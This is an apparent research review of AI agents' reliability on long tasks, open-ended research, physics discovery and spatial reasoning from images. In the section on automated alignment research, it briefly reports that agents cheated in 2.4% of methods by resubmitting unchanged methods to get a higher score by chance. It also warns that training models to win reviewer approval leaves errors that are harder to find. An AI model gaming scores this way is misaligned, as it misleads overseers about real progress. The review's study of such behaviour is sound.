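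All ten models were open-weight, and several were small. Llama 3.1 8B solved only a quarter of the short tasks, which lowers the average. The three strongest models, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, fell from about 94% on short tasks to about 81% on very long ones, roughly half the average drop across all ten. Khanal and colleagues expect that the leading commercial models, which they didn't test, would be more reliable. They limited each run to 70 steps and 120,000 tokens of input, which may have cut off some long attempts that were going well.

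How long a task takes a person was a poor guide to how hard it was for an agent. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished work, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups, while scores on document tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Extracting data from a set of documents may take a person 45 minutes, but an agent needs only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person the same time.

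*Beyond pass@1* also claims that reliability falls faster than compounding errors alone would predict, but the evidence for this is thin. The paper assumes that a long task is like four short ones in a row. Its example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and so should have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones, but managed only 22.2%. However, when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight do better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved 85% of the long tasks, compared with a predicted 74%.

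### Attempts to make agents dependable

Whether retrying a failed task works depends on why the agent failed, and many failures repeat. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier τ-bench result in which GPT-4o solved 61% of tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have solved only about 2% of tasks all eight times. It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others much less than 61% of the time.

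On the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, GPT-5 solved roughly a third every time, a third some of the time, and a third never. If it solved the middle group half of the time, its overall success rate was about 50%. Unlimited attempts and a perfect checker would raise that to about 67%, assuming that the tasks it failed every time are out of its reach. It might have solved a few of those with a hundred attempts.

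In practice the checker is the difficult part. The easiest one is to ask the model how sure it is, which works only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had generally improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones. A model's own confidence is therefore a weak checker on varied, open-ended tasks. Neither *Beyond pass@1* nor the main experiments of the Princeton study included an independent checker that could send work back.

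In one ShellBench task, agents failed to notice and hide a confidential token 18.6% of the time. A second attempt or a second reader would probably catch many of those failures. In another task, though, agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time. Most repeat attempts would miss it too, so a vote among them would not correct the error.

Giving agents a memory didn't help in the one large test of it. Khanal and colleagues added a scratchpad to their plain scaffold, where the agent could save notes and see them again at every step. On the longer tasks, six of the ten models did worse with the scratchpad and four did about the same. Kimi K2.5's score fell the most, by 0.14 on the partial-credit scale. This probably doesn't contradict GPT-6 Astra's gain from retained reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, because the plain scaffold already kept the record of the conversation.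 The scratchpad mostly repeated what the agent could already see, and writing in it used up steps.

Changing the general-purpose scaffold has had mixed effects. When METR moved its tests from its own software to a system AISI developed, the horizons of five models on the same tasks changed by up to about a third, in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164 minutes and o3 from 94 to 78, all well within the margin of error. The effects in ShellBench were larger. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in the Pi harness and 38.1% in Claude Code. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. The model generally mattered more than the harness, but the harness mattered more for the stronger models. The testers didn't try the companies' own consumer products, which might do better.

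Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, but they calculated the benefit and did not test it. They estimate that DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks would rise from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short ones. That estimate treats the whole job as one short piece. If a job has four pieces that must all succeed, the chance of success is 0.929⁴, or about 74%, which is worse than leaving the job whole. Splitting helps only if something catches a failed piece before the next one starts, as the voting software did for the Tower of Hanoi.

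The paper also suggests restarting an agent with a fresh record when it has a "meltdown", meaning it becomes disorganised, but doesn't test this. The meltdown detector measures how varied the last five tool calls were and triggers at about four different tools. Plenty of productive work is that varied, and an agent stuck repeating one call wouldn't trigger it. The strongest models triggered it most often, with DeepSeek V3 doing so on 19% of very long tasks.

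Better models have helped more than any of these aids, at least with success on longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that models with built-in reasoning were generally more reliable than those without it, though reliability improved less than accuracy. They suspect that developers have deliberately trained models for confidence that matches accuracy and for safe behaviour, since those improved, but not for consistency. If so, consistency may improve once developers train for it.

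### Unattended work inside AI companies

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Software has to be able to score the tasks, which favours jobs with a clear right answer, and few tasks carry a heavy penalty for mistakes. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

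TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports figures OpenAI published on its own researchers' use of agents. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but in October agents still failed or needed human help on about two-thirds of the tasks that take most of a working day. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models. OpenAI adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

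Fitting METR's type of curve to these percentages gives a rough estimate for shorter tasks. If the middle of each range is about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, while the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are weak evidence because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table. However, Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising it to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

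Naam compares these figures with benchmark horizons that he estimated from a general index of model ability. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference comes from METR timing newcomers to a project. An expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast, by one estimate that Naam cites. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, which could come from unclear instructions, incomplete task environments and stricter judges.

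Evidence from late 2026 suggests that a model with general tools can often complete a task that takes a person several hours, but people still can't leave it to do such tasks unattended and expect a good result most of the time. It is less certain that this is a robust gap, because the definition requires the strongest known elicitation, and these studies did not combine the best commercial models with several attempts and an independent checker.

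## Open-ended research projects

A research project can last weeks, and the researcher has to decide along the way what would count as an answer. Few benchmarks test this kind of work because software can't score it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' own authors to review what the agents wrote. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both results.

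### Two unpublished questions

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The findings weren't public, so the agents could not have memorised them or looked them up. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The other concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data and get worse without warning when new data stop resembling the old. The agents had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly, without knowing the right answers for the new data.

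Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credit, a Linux machine and web access. It could start helper agents, check its remaining time and money, and request reviews of its drafts from three outside AI reviewing services and from a helper that saw only the finished paper. The tools were general, and the scaffold contained advice about machine-learning research but none about either question.

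People stepped in three times, to patch a fault in OpenClaw, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

### What the agents managed and what the authors rejected

The agents handled the engineering better than expected. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but the OpenClaw fault was the only technical problem the agents couldn't solve themselves. The researchers also found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first ideas.

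The finished papers were much weaker. On the conference's six-point scale, where 4 is a borderline accept, the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The TabPFN agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". He thought the alarm the agent proposed instead was a version of published methods. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones.

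The other agent measured traits such as cheerfulness mainly by counting words from a list. Because it had fine-tuned the model on text typical of each trait, the count could rise even if only the vocabulary had changed. David Africa, who reviewed this paper, called the measure potentially circular and objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand. But he thought it was significant that a model could pick up the style of a malicious one without giving malicious advice, which he had not expected given earlier work.

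### Giving up too early

The agents ran into trouble when early experiments failed. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before its deadline. Kirgis and colleagues found that both agents had dropped reasonable ideas after tests too small to be conclusive and never returned to them.

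The helper that reviewed the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance, and many of its objections matched those Kirgis and colleagues made later. But the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues disagree with one another about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early idea.

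Other failures were simpler. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which is enough for rejection without review. Each agent had credit for one paid review from the best outside service, but one never used it. The agents acknowledged such rules early on and later ignored them, perhaps because the rules were missing from the summaries that replaced older parts of the record.

### Attempts to get more out of the agents

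Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve the results before, during and after the main runs.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace GPT-5.3 Codex with Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus could use the scaffold effectively |
| Raise reasoning effort from none to extra-high | Better literature review and writing, same main failures |
| Add a 48-hour exploration period before writing | Both agents still settled too early |
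| Ask Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold | Many changes, none of which fixed the main failures |
| Add a day to the deadline | No change in the agents' own verdict on their papers |
| Use GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and restart it when it stops early | Better data, otherwise similar failures |

In the pilots, with reasoning off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and turned in unreadable papers within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues didn't think the papers were worth sending to the authors. They chose extra-high reasoning for the main runs because agents often timed out at the maximum setting.

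They also read the pilot logs by hand and added instructions to prevent the failures they found. The 48-hour rule was meant to stop agents from committing to an approach too soon, but it let an agent start writing earlier if a helper judged the exploration sufficient. A version without this exception might have worked better.

Next, Kirgis and colleagues gave Fable 5 the pilot results, a full log and OpenClaw's documentation, and asked it to change the scaffold to prevent the failures from recurring. Fable repeated some of the same mistakes. It made broad changes based on a single example and swapped rules in and out without addressing the underlying problems. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable's abilities in advanced AI research, so they didn't use it for the research itself. The same limit may have affected its work on the scaffold.

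The strongest check repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex. Whenever Sol stopped with budget left, software had another copy of the model review the draft and then restarted Sol with the review. Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and left only a few hundred dollars of it for writing. It found a dataset with real changes, whereas the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But Sol's experiments were again too small, and its paper contained nothing new. Kirgis and colleagues made this assessment themselves and don't report a review by the TabPFN paper's lead author.

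### What two case studies can establish

These attempts rule out some simple explanations. Opus left more than half of its model budget unspent, so it didn't fail for lack of money. Sol still failed when software prevented it from stopping early, so early stopping wasn't the whole problem. Similar failures occurred in Codex, which a fault specific to OpenClaw can't explain.

Kirgis and colleagues didn't try some other remedies, such as fine-tuning a model for research, having an agent write several papers and submit the best, or forcing it to start over after a bad review. The agents could have started over by handing the question to a helper with a clean record, but they rarely did. OpenClaw's fault forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the other, and each restart erased part of the agent's record. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers were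 about equally bad.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the runs, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. If that was right for each paper, there was a 49% chance that both would fail. The low scores are more informative because neither paper came close to acceptance.

The experiment also has no human comparison. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more computing, and nobody asked another researcher to answer the same questions in six days. Reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Africa noted that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's, though he said he wouldn't put this in a formal review. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which could have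 influenced their design and their reading of the logs.

The failure persisted despite a serious attempt to remove it, but it isn't yet established as a robust gap. The evidence covers only two questions, and the models tested have since been surpassed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context, which might help with the forgotten instructions.

### Discovering unfamiliar laws of physics

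*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower kind of research on many more cases. It used 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion. In one, the force between two particles keeps reversing direction, and in another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments, in which it chooses where to put test particles and when to measure them. It can also use a tool to fit the constants in a law it proposes.

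At the end, the agent submits its law as Python code, with an explanation in words. The submission passes if the code's mean squared error on new trajectories is less than a tenth of their variance and a judge model scores the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4% of worlds per attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% per attempt and 36.4% at least once in five, and no open-weight model passed more than 9.1% in five attempts. If Opus had the same 26.4% chance of passing every world on each attempt, it would have passed about 78% of them at least once in five attempts. Its failures were therefore concentrated in particular worlds, as GPT-5's were on METR's tasks.

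Luck also affected the results. In the world with the reversing force, one Opus run measured particles over long periods, detected the oscillation and found the law. Another run assumed a constant force, tested it over shorter and shorter periods, all too short to show a reversal, and confidently submitted the wrong law.

Wiemann and colleagues also examined the 50 runs in which the two best models failed the prediction test on the 11 public worlds. They had Opus 4.7 summarize each run and assign one main cause for the failure.

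| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Calculation broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments didn't separate rival hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Code didn't match the reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored what the fitting tool showed | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too early | 3 | 0 |

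The exact counts deserve little weight, because Opus classified its own failures along with a competitor's and had to choose one cause even when several applied. Four of GPT-5.5's 20 failures came from a world where it had correctly identified the inverse-square law. The final test sent a particle straight through the centre, where that force becomes infinite, so the result depended on how the simulator smoothed the force there. At least one submission failed because it smoothed the force differently, which looks more like a measurement artifact than a failure to discover the law.

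The submitted laws are better evidence because anyone can read them. In a world with three kinds of particle, all ten runs by the two models assumed that every particle pulled equally hard. In the world with invisible particles, no run proposed that anything was hidden. One Opus run measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion.

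Claude Opus 4.6 was the only judge of the explanations. It preferred GPT-5.5's explanations to Opus 4.7's when the agents had two, four or eight rounds, which is some evidence that it wasn't biased towards its own model family, but doesn't show that its scores were accurate. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) found that AI judges that were reliable on one unfamiliar system of physics could be unreliable on another.

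In Zhang's own experiment, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out rules from everyday descriptions, state them precisely, apply them to new cases and review the result. Together they passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where force produces speed instead of acceleration, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complex invented world. In that last world, they nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often slipped back into ordinary physics when calculating its size. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model found none when it reviewed its own work.

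Both physics tests involved less elicitation than the research projects. Wiemann and colleagues used the default reasoning settings and describe their scores as a lower bound. Opus 4.7's results kept improving with more rounds of experiments, while GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four rounds.

### Research with a score to improve

Opus 4.8, which failed both research projects, did very well when it had a score to work towards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method,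 train the small model for about half an hour and get back a score. It could also build on the methods that had worked best for the others.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the seven cases where experienced human researchers proposed a method, the best AI method scored higher than the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

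The AI's win over people is weaker than it sounds because the 28 human researchers had only up to eight hours each to write down an idea and couldn't test or revise it. The AI's score is also the best of about 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can find many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

The agents' success didn't depend much on originality. Variations on a published technique made up 98% of the methods for reducing agreement with users' mistakes. Starting an agent from a human researcher's idea made no difference on average, and agents that tried a wider range of ideas did no better. The agents succeeded by running many experiments, each using few resources, and building on whatever scored well.

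People had also made some of the hardest decisions in advance. They chose which behaviours to fix and three to five benchmarks for each, and had software check every method for shortcuts. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to other benchmarks. Agents still cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

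A more original success came in mathematics. Zhang recounts that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI worked with nine outside mathematicians to verify the result. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail at research because they can't have new ideas, though a single announced success doesn't show how often such attempts work.

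### Is checking the difference?

One explanation for these results is that agents do well when success is easy to check and badly when checking it takes judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks that lack them, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. Opus 4.8's success with a score and failure without one fits this explanation well.

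The two experiments differed in other ways too. In the alignment study, each agent began every attempt with a fresh record, plus a file of its past results and a view of what other agents had tried. In the research projects, an agent worked on one paper for days and could keep pursuing a bad approach. Measuring how much of the difference in results came from the score would require running both tasks in the same scaffold.

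Some failures don't fit this explanation. A page limit is very easy to check, yet both research agents broke it. In *DiscoverPhysics*, agents could see from the fitting tool how badly a proposed law matched their data, but one GPT-5.5 run got about the same poor fit four times in a row without trying a different kind of law. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they could keep notes on what they learned.

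Agents have also done some open-ended work well. The research agents chose promising hypotheses, a task that requires judgement, well enough to satisfy experts. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, an agent using OpenClaw built and released an iPhone app, a long and messy job with no score to guide it.

A better, narrower explanation is that agents do well when they can make many quick attempts and each one returns a result they can trust and build on. They do much worse when a bad result means the approach itself is wrong, because they tend to adjust the approach instead of replacing it. The alignment agents faced this problem less often because a failed method took only half an hour and there were always other methods to copy.

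If this is right, better feedback on research papers might improve agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use AI reviewers to train models for research, since the reviewers rejected the agents' drafts more reliably than the agents improved them. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing the same reviewers on the two human papers would have been useful.

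Bowkis and colleagues also warn that, because human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks, training a model to win approval would leave mainly the errors that reviewers tend to miss. The mistakes in the two rejected papers were easy for experts to spot, but a model trained to satisfy reviewers might make ones that are harder to find.

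## Spatial reasoning from images

Most of the tasks so far were given to models as text. Vision-language models also take images, and they answer in text. They can describe a photograph or explain a chart, but they often make mistakes when the answer depends on exactly where things are in the picture. An early report of this weakness, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), has the subtitle *Failing to translate detailed visual features into words*, which suggests that the models detect the details but can't express them. Researchers have since tested that idea by showing models the same information in several forms, examining their internal states and retraining them. The results support it well for some spatial tasks and poorly for others.

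### One grid, drawn two ways

In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) drew 15 grids, each 15 by 15, and filled between 24 and 94 of the 225 cells in each. Levental made two images of every grid. One used a typewriter font, with a full stop for each empty cell and a # for each filled cell. The other showed filled cells as black squares on white without gridlines, so neighbouring squares merged into larger shapes. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to copy out the grids from both versions without code or image-processing tools. Because both versions were images, the characters went through the same visual processing as the squares.

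Counting the cells that a model copied correctly gives a misleading score. About 60 of the 225 cells were filled on average, so a model that marked every cell as empty would be right 73% of the time. Levental therefore relied on F1, which ignores correctly copied empty cells. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the cells marked as filled that really were filled, with recall *R*, the share of the filled cells that the model found:

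F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. On the squares, Claude had a precision of 34.5% and a recall of 25.9%, for an F1 of 29.6%.

| Model | F1 on characters | F1 on squares | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 53.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 34.1 |

On squares, all three models had a lower F1 than the roughly 42% a model would get by marking every cell as filled (100% recall and about 27% precision). Claude marked too few cells and put many of them in the wrong place. ChatGPT marked too many on the fuller grids and sometimes wrote rows of 16 or 17 characters. Gemini did best on the five emptiest grids, with an average F1 of 68%, but on fuller ones it repeated the same L-shape whatever the picture showed.

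Levental then tried two intermediate versions on three of the grids. Printing a small 1 in each black square and a 0 in each white one raised Claude's F1 to about 80% and Gemini's to about 86%, and both copied the emptiest grid perfectly. Levental describes the digits as harmful to ChatGPT, but it scored 51% with them and only about 39% on plain squares. Drawing the grid with square text characters gave all three models between 69% and 77%. The models did better the more the picture resembled familiar text. Levental suggests that they behave as if they recognise characters in an image and treat them much like typed text, which preserves their order, but have only a rough sense of position for everything else. The experiment observed only the models' answers, not how they process images.

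The models' software shrinks large images, but any resulting blur probably doesn't explain much of the errors on solid squares. Shrinking should hurt small characters at least as much, and the models could still read those. Missing gridlines don't explain much either, since adding them raised Claude's F1 only from 29.6% to 32.6%.

A better objection is that the two versions differ in more than appearance, because a model can copy a # as a # but has to measure a black region and convert it into rows and columns. Levental recommends asking for a list of coordinates instead of a copied grid, which might help separate errors in seeing from errors in writing, but did not run that test. The study also has no human comparison and only one trial per condition, except that Levental ran Gemini twice and reported the better run. These limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but a model that does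 worse than it would by marking every cell as filled has clearly missed most of what the image shows.

### How an image reaches the answer

An image passes through three parts of a typical vision-language model:

1. The image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The projector converts those lists into the format that the model uses for text tokens.
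3. The language layers process the converted patches together with the question and produce the answer, one token at a time.

In *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) suspected that two common design choices make vision-language models lose spatial information. The first is the encoder's training. Many developers use CLIP or a similar encoder, which learned by matching whole images to their captions. An encoder can match a caption such as "a cup and a book" by recognising the objects, without knowing exactly where they are. The second is that the language layers usually receive the image patches as one long sequence. In a picture with 16 patches to a row, the patch to the right of number 20 is number 21, but the patch directly below is number 36, so the model has to learn that two patches 16 places apart are neighbours.

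Alam and colleagues trained several versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. They swapped its CLIP image encoder for three others and gave some versions a separate row and column number for each image patch. The AIMv2 encoder, whose training put more weight on detail, raised accuracy on one counting test from 47% to 74%. But the original CLIP version still had the best score on three of the seven tests. Adding row and column numbers to it lowered its counting score from 47% to 29%.

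Both choices affect what a model can do, but changing them didn't remove the weakness. The differences between model families were larger. On a test of statements about where objects are in photographs, the best LLaVA version scored 60%, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, a model of similar size, scored 89%. Taking the objects away shows that the problem isn't solved, despite Qwen2.5-VL's high score.

### Sophon: simple patterns without objects

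*Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) tests models on pictures of points, so they can't fall back on knowledge of everyday objects, such as that cups usually stand on tables. Each picture shows a set of blue points and a set of red points in the same pattern, which differ by one change in position, angle or size. The points lie along a line, on an *x*–*y* grid or on a polar grid, which locates a point by its angle and its distance from a centre. A question may ask whether the two sets line up, which way the red points should move, which of two pictures shows the better match, or how large the change is.

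Thirty untrained people scored between 84% and 94% on seven of the eight kinds of question that Gazak and colleagues marked as right or wrong, and 71% on the eighth. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83%, GPT-5.4 81% and Claude Opus 4.6 77%. Four small open-weight models scored between 47% and 52%, about chance, although such models score 85% to 94% on established spatial tests. Qwen2.5-VL answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about one kind of rotation. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with more than four times as many parameters scored only 3.6 points higher overall. Grok-4.20, a commercial model, scored 50% because it kept giving the same answer, and allowing more randomness in its output recovered only part of the difference.

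Because the small models are open-weight, Gazak and colleagues could look for the point at which the information disappeared. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers. If *h* is the list of numbers at some layer, the probe computes

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

and answers "left" if *s* is positive and "right" if it is negative. The weights *w* and *b* come from labelled examples. A weighted sum can't do much reasoning of its own, so an accurate probe shows that the answer is already in the numbers in an easily readable form.

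Probes on the image encoders identified the direction of change 83% to 85% of the time, while the complete open models did so 35% to 55% of the time. Probes on the language layers distinguished left from right 80% to 86% of the time, including at the last layer, just before the model produced its answer. When the models were wrong, the correct word was typically ranked second.

Gazak and colleagues also gave LLaVA-NeXT, one of the small models, the points' coordinates as text instead of a picture. On the points along a line, its accuracy rose from 47% to 89% at judging whether the sets matched and from 41% to 85% at choosing a direction. The language layers could therefore do the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, went from 76% to 100% on the first of these tasks, so it too was less accurate when it had to work from the picture.

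### Repairing the small models

Gazak and colleagues then fine-tuned the small models on 1,000 Sophon questions using LoRA. This method leaves each original table of parameters *W* unchanged and trains a small correction *BA*, the product of two narrow tables, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a correction of the size used here has about 1.6% as many numbers as the original.

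Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 25 to 35 points. Probe results on the encoders hardly changed, so the gain did not come from better visual encoding. To find its source, the researchers fine-tuned only some of the layers at a time. Training only the earlier language layers gave 96% to 102% of the gain from training all of them, while training only the last few gave −3% to 17%. With the earlier layers trained, three of the four models scored 82% to 86%, as high as the commercial models, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-VL, reached 71%.

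Gazak and colleagues conclude that vision-language models "do not have a capability gap for spatial reasoning". They believe that the models encode the spatial information but fail to use it in their answers, and that targeted fine-tuning fixes this. Their evidence is strong for changes in position or size. Probes on the encoders were 97% to 100% accurate on both, and the models solved the problem when it was given as text.

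The repair is less localized than "earlier layers" suggests, since in one of the models these are 23 of the 28 language layers. Training them might have let existing information through, or it might have taught the model to make a new comparison. If the only fault were that existing information was blocked, the repair should help with any question whose answer is already in the encoder's output. Gazak and colleagues tested this prediction in several ways.

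| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of Sophon questions | New questions of the same kinds | Up 25 to 35 points |
| Polar grid only | *x*–*y* grid | Up 22 to 50 points in every model |
| *x*–*y* grid only | Polar grid | No gain for Qwen2.5-VL, modest gains for the LLaVA models |
| Rotation only | Rotation | Qwen2.5-VL stayed at chance |
| A mixture of Sophon questions | The same patterns in new colours | Down 11 to 30 points in three models, but still above chance |
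| A mixture of Sophon questions | BLINK Spatial, an established test with photographs | Qwen2.5-VL gained 4.4 points, but lost ground with more training |

The polar training carried over well, so the models learned more than a list of answers. But the other rows are hard to reconcile with a general fix, since a model that could see which way a set of dots had shifted wouldn't need retraining when the dots changed colour. Training on the *x*–*y* grid also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on polar direction questions from 51% to 26%, because it answered them with the directions it had just learned.

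Rotation is the weakest part of the case. Encoder probes identified its direction only 57% to 78% of the time, which suggests that some of the information was missing or hard to read from the start. Training Qwen2.5-VL on a thousand rotation-only examples left its accuracy on rotation at 51% and made it worse at questions about position. Its estimates of rotation size seemed to improve, with the average error falling from 22° to 10.5°, but 44% of the new answers were one of three fixed values that happened to be close to the average angle. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on one kind of rotation question rose from 53% to 90% when the right answer was the last option, so it was largely choosing the last option.

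Gazak and colleagues acknowledge that the repair is narrow. Their results show that the small models had information about position and size but lacked a way to use it. Whether that counts as lacking an ability depends on how much of the ability consists of using the information. Either way, the small models still can't do the task alone, but at least one system built on them can. Gazak and colleagues couldn't run the same internal tests on commercial models, so nobody knows how much of those models' remaining error has the same cause.

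### What prompts and tools change

Asking models to think before answering did little to improve results on Sophon. Gazak and colleagues had models describe the picture first and answer in a second message. The small models used the right vocabulary but often described the picture wrongly, and in 25% to 30% of cases they described it correctly and then gave an answer that didn't match. Claude Opus 4.6 described the pictures correctly 84% of the time, but its answers contradicted its descriptions a third of the time, and its accuracy on rotation was only 54%. When it described the picture and answered in one reply, its answer contradicted its description on 56% of rotation questions and 4% of position questions.

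Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, looked at why such prompts can backfire. They asked ten open-weight models which quarter of a photograph an object was in. For each quarter, they averaged the model's internal numbers at the word naming the object. They then changed those numbers during a new question:

*h* ← *h* + *α*(*C*ₜ − *C*ₛ)

Here *C*ₛ is the average for the quarter that contained the object, *C*ₜ is the average for another quarter, and *α* sets the strength of the push. If this push moves the model's answer to the new quarter more often than a random push of the same size does, the model is using that information to choose its answer.

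When the prompt asked only for a letter, the push affected the answer in all ten models. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the effect nearly or completely disappeared in eight of them. When it asked the model to describe where it saw the object, the push affected all ten again. In InternVL3-8B, the push moved the answer about 24 percentage points more often than a random push under the first prompt, no more often under the second, and 16 points more often under the third. The third prompt also made models write out intermediate steps, so the extra text did not cause the effect to disappear. General reasoning seems to have made the models rely less on the picture, and asking them to look at it seems to have reversed this.

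This is useful advice for writing prompts, but it doesn't show that the better prompt makes answers more accurate. Wang and Xu measured the effect of their own intervention in the models. In Janus, the model that responded most strongly, that intervention changed the accuracy of full written answers by zero points. The step-by-step prompt also didn't erase the information. In four of the ten models, the effect mostly or completely disappeared at the object's name but returned in later layers at the end of the prompt.

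The wording of the answer options can affect a model's score more than its reasoning does. On questions about whether points should move towards or away from the centre of a polar grid, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85% with two suitable directions to choose from and 26% with six. Part of the gap is a measurement artifact, because Gazak and colleagues' software took the last direction word in a reply as the answer. But the model also started to describe rotation where there was none.

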